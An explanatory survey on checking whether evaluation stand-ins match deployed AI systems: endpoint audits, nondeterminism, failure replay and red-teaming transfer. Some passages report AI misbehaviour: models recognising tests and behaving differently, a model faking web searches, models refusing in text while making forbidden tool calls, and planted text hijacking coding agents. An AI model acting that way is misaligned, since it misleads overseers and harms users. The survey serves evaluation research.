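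A model can fail the test even when the host hasn't changed it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, because hosts run models with different software. It also found that the test rarely caught lower-precision versions of smaller models. In another case, an endpoint for the open model Mistral failed every time because the host's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position.

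Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, discovered the missing space while testing a method that is less sensitive to such details:

1. Send a prompt to the endpoint once and to a trusted local copy 100 times.
2. Score all 101 answers by how unusual their words are under the local copy's own probabilities.
3. Record where the endpoint's answer ranks among the other 100.
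4. Repeat with about 100 different prompts.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks will be spread evenly from lowest to highest. If too many are near the top, the endpoint is producing text that the trusted model seldom produces. Each prompt goes to the endpoint only once and can be an ordinary question, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise the test and send those requests to the real model. But the method missed most versions stored at 8-bit precision. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, the method also requires the reference model's probabilities, whereas the older test needs only text from both sides. In practice, this limits the method to open models.

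### Resellers of closed models

For closed models, an auditor can use the maker's official API as the reference. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this to check resellers of access to models such as Claude and GPT. They asked for obscure numerical facts, like the boiling point of a little-known chemical, and kept the questions to which the official model repeatedly gave the same answer. The answer doesn't have to be right, because a mistake that only one model makes every time identifies it just as well.

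The official Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers that differed from its own recorded answers on 4.3% of the questions. On two resale platforms, the model sold under that name differed from those recorded answers on 19.7% and 47.9% of the questions. Across six platforms, the researchers flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which were offered as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, so the count could easily have been five. But none of 28 genuine endpoints failed when the researchers retested them in September 2026, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the clearest cases.

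Fang and colleagues describe a flag as an inconsistency with the official API and don't claim to know its cause. The platform might have substituted a cheaper model or added something that changes the answers. Whatever the cause, a researcher who bought access from a reseller shouldn't count results from a flagged endpoint as evidence about the official model, let alone about the chat product.

### What a matching endpoint leaves open

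Passing one of these tests is evidence about the model behind an endpoint, but it gives little evidence about the prompts, filters and tools around the model in a chat product.

Some tests are designed to be unaffected by prompts. Fang and colleagues gave genuine endpoints different role instructions, temperatures and reference documents, and their method raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while the test by Gao and colleagues raised 29. In 25 of the 30 trials the endpoint had a role instruction, which can change the distribution of answers, so those alarms may have correctly detected a change in the outputs even though the model was the same. An auditor has to decide whether to check the outputs or the model before choosing a test.

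A test that is sensitive to prompts can still miss an important instruction if its questions don't trigger it. Zhu and colleagues reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, because these affected ordinary conversations. But an instruction about elections might not change the model's responses in a test about chemistry or everyday chat. Likewise, a filter that blocks dangerous requests will not act during a test made up only of harmless questions.

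*AgentProv* (2026) extends the matching test to tools by comparing how often two endpoints choose each one. It uses exact matches of tool names, just as the colour example uses exact matches of "red" and "blue". Two endpoints could choose search equally often and still give users different facts if their search engines returned different pages.

An equality test between an API and a chat window would not solve the problem either, because the chat product's system prompt would probably make the test fail even if the weights were identical. Obscure factual questions, asked with search switched off, might work better because the answers depend less on instructions. They could help establish whether the chat windows and APIs in the benchmark study were serving the same models, though they might miss a small update.

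### The case for API audits

Testing chatbots only through chat windows would produce much less evidence. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours, to avoid burdening the companies or triggering their defences against bots. Six of their nine benchmarks originally contained 28,659 questions in total. Putting them all to one system at that rate would take about 24 days, so they used a selection of 858. They also warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of a chat window, which could stop other researchers from repeating the work.

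An API also gives the auditor control. Wang and colleagues could add a system prompt, change nothing else and measure the effect. A company can change the prompt, model and filters of its chat product on the same day, and an outsider who notices a difference can't tell which change caused it. Tests are easier to repeat through an API if the company keeps a dated version of the model available. Chat products rarely let users choose a dated version.

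Pu and colleagues want regulators to make companies provide an API that reproduces what consumers get. That would remove much of the problem, but researchers would still have to check that API against the product. OpenAI had offered endpoints for evaluating ChatGPT's models, and those endpoints gave misleading results in the study of delusions.

Auditors can combine tests of the API and the chat product. Suppose a team asks 10,000 voting questions through an API and finds that 12% of the answers are wrong. On the same day, it asks the chat product a random 400 of them. On 30 of these, only the chat product is wrong, and on 14, only the API is wrong. The chat product's error rate is therefore higher by (30 − 14)/400, or 4 percentage points, so the best estimate of its error rate on all 10,000 questions is 16%. The uncertainty is about 3 points either way, nearly all of it from the small sample.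 At 150 questions every three hours, the chat product test takes about eight hours. The 4-point correction applies only to questions like these, and the team has to measure it again whenever the company may have changed the API or the chat product.

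## Replaying a failure on a copy of the system

A company investigating its own system knows which model it runs, so it can work with a much closer copy than an outside auditor can. Suppose a shop uses an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools and reading their results, and the agent issues a refund it should have refused. The shop wants to know which of the 40 steps in the log to fix. Investigators load the same weights, restore the database and conversation as they were at step 12, delete a misleading message and let the copy continue, and this time it refuses the refund.

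The deletion may have prevented the failure, or the copy might have refused the refund anyway. To tell which, the investigators need to know how much the copy varies from run to run and whether it behaves like the agent that failed.

### Rounding and batch size

Even at temperature zero, when a language model always picks the most probable next token, the same weights and prompt often produce different text from one run to the next. This happens because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum, and a language model does a huge number of additions for every token. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

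Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that the order changes with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. Chips divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. A common theory was that the order changes because a chip adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result each time.

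The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

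In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues had already measured the effect on accuracy. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices). Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half the questions, and its text varied between runs on every question. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, its output never changed.

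*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such differences significantly changed token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly changed those near 0 or 1. An agent writes so many tokens that some of its choices between tokens will be close, and each choice affects what it reads and does next.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran six coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. Even at temperature zero, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten runs with identical settings. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

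### Copies at lower precision

Investigators may also use a compressed copy that fits on cheaper hardware. *Quantization* rounds each weight much more coarsely so that it takes fewer bits to store, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared its effects with ordinary variation in two models that choose from fixed options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. Restarting the server, changing the batch size or changing the software that ran the model altered between 0 and 22 of 2,400 decisions. Quantizing to 8 bits altered 21 to 51, and quantizing to 4 bits altered 84 to 139.

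Accuracy scores can hide these changes. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original. But it missed 436 that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 430 that the original had missed.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found a similar pattern in safety tests. An 8-bit copy reworded most replies and changed the safety label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but left the overall rate about the same. Such a copy can support a claim about how often the original misbehaves, but it's less reliable for showing which prompts make the original misbehave.

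Sampling, or choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, can matter as much as compression. Two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B got different labels on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, had a different overall rate from the original, and its labels were less stable from run to run than the original's.

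### What a deterministic copy leaves out

Investigators who control the server can remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order in which numbers are added. They can then change one thing, such as the prompt, and be sure that any difference comes from that change. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recommends such runs as "diagnostic controls" but warns that they do not show the agent will be deterministic in use.

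An agent deployed at a higher temperature can take many paths from the same starting point, but the deterministic copy takes only one. Suppose the shop's agent checks the refund policy in 60% of runs and skips it in 40%, and skipping it always leads to a wrong refund. The deployed agent fails in 40% of runs, while the copy, at temperature zero, always checks the policy and never fails. If the percentages were reversed, the copy would always fail.

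Bjarnason and colleagues measured a large difference of this kind. With the same tools, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. Investigators therefore can't assume that lowering the temperature is harmless, or correct for it by a fixed amount. They can instead keep the deployed temperature and run the copy with many seeds, which makes each run repeatable without limiting the agent to one path.

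Someone who uses a hosted model may not have these controls. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned no error when given a temperature setting it doesn't support, and sampled at its default instead. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

### Changing a step and rerunning the rest

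A step in a run has a causal effect on the outcome if changing it, and then rerunning everything after it, changes how often the run fails. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, turned this definition into a tool. It treats a run as a chain of decisions and tool results that ends in a good or bad outcome, and tests each step as follows:

1. Keep all the recorded steps before it.
2. Ask the same model to make this decision again from the same state.
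3. Let the agent continue to the end, making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat many times and compare the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run.

The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation, or switch to another model from that step on.

In this test, a harmless early step can appear to cause the failure. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose also that the decision goes wrong 80% of the time. The recorded run failed, so its failure rate is 100%. Redrawing the decision lowers the rate to 80%. Redrawing the lookup also lowers it to 80%, because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing either of the last two steps changes nothing. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is the decision.

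This rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come after the original mistake. If the agent made a final check that caught 10% of wrong refunds, redrawing the check would also sometimes prevent the failure. With enough reruns, the rule would pick the check instead of the decision.

When a failure needs two steps to go wrong together, Causal Agent Replay divides the credit between them using Shapley values, as SHAP does for inputs. One of Shah's artificial tests has two such steps. If each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, the run fails 9% of the time with neither step held as recorded, 30% of the time with one held, and always with both held. Holding a step first adds 0.21 to the failure rate, and holding it second adds 0.70, so each step's share is the average, 0.455. The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases like this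 one, where the causes were known.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) identifies the steps responsible for a failed run by trying to repair them. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The program inserts each correction and reruns the steps that follow. The step counts as responsible if any of the three turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%, across tests of mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

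In the web and medical tests, however, a language model only predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each test by hand and found that about one in ten was wrong. The repair prompts also included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on the web questions by 21 percentage points, from only 21.9%. If a correction works because it contains the answer, its success is weak evidence about which step went wrong.

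Chance can also make a step look responsible for the failure. If an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on each rerun, at least one of three reruns will succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), even if the corrections do nothing.

A replay can only find causes that the investigators can change. One example in Sharma (2026), *CausalLoss-Fin*, is a payment agent that closes a case because a system fault dropped the message saying the payment had gone through. A method that changes only the agent's own steps will identify one of those steps as the cause, although the agent never received the information it needed. Sharma planted 365 losses caused by such faults, and a method limited to the agent's steps attributed all of them, about $114,000 in total, to the agent. Testing the faults one at a time also failed when two faults were each enough to cause the loss, because the loss still occurred after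 either one was repaired alone. The agents were simple programs rather than language models, so every rerun was exact.

### Labels made by reading transcripts

Rerunning agents is expensive, so many studies ask a person or a language model to read the log and name the step that went wrong. Shah reports that the best methods find the labelled step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs.

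Counting labels doesn't reveal causes either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, looked at where agents had picked up the malicious content that led to unsafe actions in a set of safety tests. In 84.9% of cases, it had arrived in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the test tasks had delivered the content that way, so the figure doesn't show that agents have a particular weakness in how they treat such responses.

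A high score on a labelled benchmark may also require no understanding of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure, without reading anything. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of simulated customer-service runs. This is because the agent had usually given up and handed the customer to a human, and by convention the label goes to the step where it gave up.

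The range of 67% to 96% comes from those three sets, which Naagarajan and Streif built themselves, though later work has cited it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. On the hand-written part of Who&When, the same rule was right 12% of the time.

Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step after which the agent could no longer complete the task. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those failures, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

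### Subtracting what the agent would have done anyway

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether it works, and adds a control for lucky reruns. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures that tended to recur and gave the logs to 13 models. Each model had to choose one step and one replacement action. The program then did the following:

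1. It rebuilt the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checked that every tool result matched the record byte for byte.
2. It carried out the replacement action and let the original agent continue, five times.
3. It went back to the same step, repeated the agent's *original* action and let the agent continue, five times. This is the placebo.

The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

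The placebo matters because agents often recover when given another try. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had kept only failures that rarely recovered in an earlier test from a different point in the run.

xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest score in the October 2026 results, at 51.3 points, though the tests could not reliably distinguish any two of the 13 models. The agent succeeded 53.2% of the time after corrections by DeepSeek V4 Pro and 52.3% after corrections by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But DeepSeek had tended to choose steps from which the agent often recovered unaided, so after subtracting the placebo result, its score was 42.3 points and Gemini's was 48.4.

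In one case, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five tries, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes in five, compared with none for the placebo. Another changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times when nothing was changed. A benchmark with a single correct label would have counted step 34 as a wrong answer, even though changing that step often fixed the run.

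OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last, so naming the last step is not a good strategy here. A good score shows only that one action at the chosen step could make the run succeed. The original mistake may have come earlier.

### Copies that agree with each other and not with the original

A placebo shows what the copy would have done without the change, but not whether the copy behaves like the run that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this directly in November 2026 and found a fault that an obvious check had missed.

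In one experiment, researchers used simulated tasks in which tools fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the language model with a fixed program that had the right actions built in, so any differences had to come from the environment or the copying. They saved snapshots at 24 points and restored each five times. The restored data were identical, byte for byte.

They then let the live run and the restored copies continue, all with the same random seed. At each of the 24 points, the five copies behaved identically, but they differed from the live run at 9 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one. Runs with unrelated random numbers would be expected to differ about as often, 45% and 84% of the time.

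The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A seed fixes that sequence, and the program uses the numbers in order. Suppose the sequence gives six successive tool calls these outcomes: succeed, succeed, fail, succeed, fail, succeed. If the live run has made three calls before the snapshot, its next three will succeed, fail and succeed. Each copy starts from the beginning of the sequence, so its next three will succeed, succeed and fail. The copies all match one another, but they don't reproduce the live run.

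Pakhomov and Nijkamp repaired the fault by saving the position in the sequence along with the snapshot. They also tried rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded steps from the start, which moves the program to the right position automatically:

| What they compared | Points that differed, 5% failure rate | Points that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and restored snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
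| Five restored snapshots with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and snapshot with saved position | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and state rebuilt from the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The fault would not have shown in the final grades, because the program retried each failed call until it worked and so finished with the same grade whichever calls had failed. A language model might react to an extra failure by giving up or trying another tool, which could change its grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

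Copies may all share the same fault, so agreement among them is no evidence that they agree with the original. At least one comparison has to be with the original run. Canale and Soulis check each tool result against the record of that run, but this covers only the steps before the change.

Differences in arithmetic can also make a copy give repeatable results that don't match the original system's. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted one program for running models and got exactly the same results on all 2,400 decisions. But that program disagreed with their reference program on 6 decisions for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. They also cite an experiment with two versions of a server's multiplication routine. Each version reproduced its own output exactly after a restart, but the two never produced the same text.

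Even when a rerun matches the original exactly, the system can give different outputs to the same prompt within a run. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested agents in Polish at temperature zero, and a repeat of one experiment reproduced all 80 runs exactly. But when the same prompt appeared twice within the main experiment, the two outputs matched in 100 of 180 pairs. The researchers suggest that the output may depend on where the prompt appears in the sequence of tasks.

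### Exact replay and equal distributions

How closely a copy must match the original depends on the claim it is used to support. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish *exact replay*, in which the copy repeats the original run in every detail, from *distributional equality*. Under distributional equality, individual runs may differ, but each kind of outcome is as likely in the copy as in the original.

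| Claim | What the copy needs |
|---|---|
| These tool failures, in this order, led to the wrong refund | Exact replay |
| This particular run would have succeeded without the message | Exact replay, with the same random numbers after the change |
| The message makes a wrong refund more likely | Distributional equality, with many reruns |
| The agent skips the policy check in 40% of runs | Distributional equality, with many reruns |

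For language models, the claim about this particular run is hard to establish even with an exact copy. Deleting the message changes the model's probabilities, and its text soon diverges from the original, so the same random number may select a word in a different sentence. Shah leaves this problem for later work.

Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of four repeated calls gave the same reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did.

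The shop's investigators can still make a claim about probability. Suppose they restore step 12 and run the copy 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. If the copy issues the wrong refund in 30 of the runs with the message and 5 of the runs without it, the message raises the copy's failure rate by 25 percentage points, give or take about 10. To apply this to the deployed agent, they also have to show that the unedited copy fails about as often as the deployed agent does. One recorded failure can't show that, because the deployed agent's chance of failing might have been 90% or 1%. They could decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, then run both systems many times on the same task from the beginning, using test accounts.

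Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, reports a measured rate of agreement between its copies and the original. Shah's tool can calculate how often a replay repeats the recorded actions, but the paper gives no figure.

Where the rerun starts also limits what it can show. If the misleading message arrived at step 8 and the agent changed the customer's record because of it at step 10, deleting the message at step 12 leaves the wrong record in place. The rerun then measures only the effect of keeping the message in view from step 12 on. To measure the message's whole effect, the investigators have to restore the state before step 8 and run the agent from there with and without the message.

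## Red-team findings from a stand-in

*Red-teaming* means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, ideally before its users find them. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in models and neglect the systems built around them. But red teams can't always test the full system, because the product may be unfinished or its filters may hide the answers that testers need to see. They then test a stand-in, such as an earlier version, the model without its filters, or a different model.

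### Comparing failures input by input

Suppose a team tries the same 1,000 test inputs on a stand-in and in production, meaning on the deployed system:

| | Production fails | Production passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in fails | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Stand-in passes | 18 | 942 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The stand-in and production have similar overall failure rates, at 4% and 3% respectively. But 28 of the stand-in's 40 failures (70%) are false alarms, and it misses 18 of production's 30 failures (60%).

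The stand-in is still useful for choosing which inputs to test in production. An input that breaks the stand-in has a 30% chance of breaking production, compared with about 2% for other inputs. A team that can run only 40 tests in production would find 12 failures by retrying inputs that broke the stand-in, but only about one by choosing inputs at random.

One careful test on the deployed system can confirm a failure found on a stand-in. The team sends the same input to the product as users get it and judges the answer by the same standard. If the product also fails, the finding holds regardless of how closely the stand-in resembles the product. A pass is less conclusive when answers vary from run to run, so the team may need to repeat the test.

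A clean result can't be corrected this way. The 18 missed failures are among the 960 inputs that the stand-in passed, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Any one of the 960 would probably pass in production too. To find all 18, the team would have to run every one of the 960 in production, and it would then no longer be relying on the stand-in.

Confirmed failures also don't give production's failure rate. The 12 confirmed here are 1.2% of the inputs, well below the true 3%.

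### How much a clean test should change beliefs

When harm is rare, even a clean test of the production system may show little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a result shows with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

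Kaur compares a system that causes harm on one prompt in 1,000 with one that does so on one in 2,000. The chances that each passes a test of 520 prompts are

0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594 and 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.771

so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two systems equally likely would lower the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 44%. A single harmful answer among the 520 has a ratio of 1.54 and would raise it to 61%.

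Part of the weakness comes from comparing two fairly similar systems. If the alternative is a system that never causes harm, the ratio is 0.594 and the probability that the system is the riskier one falls to 37%, which is still far from reassuring.

Clean tests are much stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones. With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, the same 520 clean prompts reduce the odds that the system is the riskier one about 14-fold. Even one failure would favour the safer system, because the riskier one would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur calculates that a tenfold reduction takes 458 clean prompts for a harm rate of one in 100, 4,602 for one in 1,000 and 46,049 for one in 10,000. These figures treat the prompts as independent, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. A moderate correlation within groups of 25 similar prompts would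 make 520 prompts only as informative as about 150 independent ones.

A skilled search can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would elicit harm from 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of risky to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is about as strong as the evidence from 4,400 clean prompts for the one-in-1,000 harm. But a high success rate alone doesn't make a campaign informative. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67.

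To learn how often a campaign succeeds against risky systems, the team has to try it on a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The control is itself a stand-in, so if the real target recognises tests and behaves better during them, the rate measured on the control will be too high for the target.

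### Adding doubt about transfer

All of these ratios assume that the team tested the production system itself. Suppose that it tested a stand-in instead. There is an even chance that the stand-in has the same harm rate as production, and otherwise its results have nothing to do with production's. Suppose also that an unrelated stand-in would pass the 520 prompts 68% of the time. The ratio for a clean result becomes

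(0.5 × 0.594 + 0.5 × 0.68) ÷ (0.5 × 0.771 + 0.5 × 0.68) = 0.88

and the probability of the riskier system falls only from 50% to 47%.

A larger test can't remove this doubt. Suppose production is either unsafe or never fails, and the team runs so many prompts that any unsafe stand-in would certainly fail. If half of all unrelated stand-ins are safe, a clean result has a probability of 0.25 when production is unsafe and 0.75 when it is safe. This ratio of one-third lowers the probability that production is unsafe from 50% to 25%. More prompts on the stand-in can't lower it further, so the team would need evidence about transfer, or tests in production.

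### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long studied when a substitute measure is good enough. Waiting for patients in a trial to die or recover can take years, so researchers often track a *surrogate endpoint* that changes sooner, such as blood pressure.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, showed how harmful it can be to rely on a stand-in measure. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and doctors were prescribing drugs that suppress those beats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then gave them either a drug or a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they reduced the extra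 beats.

The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter requirement. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a surrogate should capture all of the treatment's effect on the true outcome. If researchers already know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their estimate of the patient's risk. The heart drugs did not meet this requirement, because patients whose extra beats had been suppressed still died more often if they kept taking the drugs.

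*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists four conditions that researchers use in practice. The treatment must improve both the surrogate and the true outcome, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the true outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small study can meet the last condition simply because it has too few patients to detect a remaining effect.

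For a red team, the treatment is a change to the system, such as more safety training. Suppose a developer's change fixes only the 28 failures unique to the stand-in. The stand-in's failures fall from 40 to 12, while production still fails on 30 inputs. The stand-in's failures were a good guide to which inputs might break production, but its improvement made no difference to users. Validating a stand-in for judging such changes therefore requires making several changes to both systems and comparing the effects.

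*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A developer could instead ask how accurately a change's effect on the stand-in predicts its effect in production. The answer would apply only to similar changes, just as a surrogate validated for one drug may fail for another.

### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI directly compared a stand-in with production. They had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used these replies to predict how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They then measured the real rates after release.

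Across three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are so much more common than others that forecasts would correlate strongly even if they got only the rough size of each rate right. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

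They also predicted better than a test set closer to ordinary red-teaming, made up of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Among disallowed-content categories where the rate changed by at least that much, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13, and the test set did so in 7.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations. Even with the right weights and realistic conversations, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors, rather than the use of older conversations. With a perfect copy of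 the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The method also misses rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Another problem with ordinary tests is that models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts from several standard test sets, it identified at least 98.9% of them as tests. It gave the same label to about 5% of both real and simulated conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results can misrepresent how it behaves in deployment, even when the test is run on the exact production model.

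### The same weights in another setting

Refusals in chat are a poor guide to what a model does when it can use tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) tested six models with tool access and found cases in which a model refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of safe tool calls by 21 percentage points for the most robust model and 57 for the most sensitive.

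*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that, in the worst case, chat and tool behaviour diverged on 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts and rules the same with and without tools, and found that models that obeyed the rules in text broke them once they had tools.

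Safety can also differ between two settings that both involve tools. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested whether attackers could hijack Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with planted text. In web-browsing tasks, none of 140 attempts succeeded. In coding tasks, the most effective method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The average success rates across all the coding methods were 33% and 67%.

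Saban suggests that developers had concentrated their safety training on browsing. The experiment can't establish this, because the coding tests also used different attacks and a different scoring method. But it does show that passing a browser test is no reason to expect these models to be safe as coding agents.

Failures found on older models may not carry over to newer ones either. Earlier papers reported attack success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly against older models. Saban imitated several of their methods, but none of 40 attempts worked on the two newer models. Most of the papers had not released their exact attacks, so Saban worked from descriptions, and the original attacks might still succeed.

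### Refusals after distillation

Distillation can change a model's safety behaviour even when it preserves other abilities. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training students to imitate a teacher on harmless tasks made them better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. *DART* (2026) likewise found that a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

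*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that student models became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though o1-mini itself was jailbroken in only 3.1% of tests. The researchers suggest that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses, though they also consider other causes.

Students can also inherit real faults from their teachers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. A failure found on a student is therefore worth testing on the teacher, but the student's failure rate could be very different from the teacher's.

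### Using similar and dissimilar stand-ins

Testing with several stand-ins may reveal more of the target's weaknesses than testing with one, especially if the stand-ins differ. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using some that closely resemble the target and some that don't. They expect similar models to share more of the target's weaknesses, and dissimilar ones to cover weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

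They score the similarity of two networks from 0 to 1 by comparing the networks' internal responses to the same inputs. For image networks, which mostly score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, they suggest using more than two stand-ins, including at least one that scores above about 0.55 and one below about 0.35.

The table of 1,000 inputs shows why using varied stand-ins could help. The first stand-in caught 12 of production's 30 failures. A nearly identical second stand-in would catch mostly the same 12. But one that also catches 40% of production's failures, independently of the first, would find about seven of the remaining 18. After confirming the failures in production, the team would know of about 19 and still be missing about 11.

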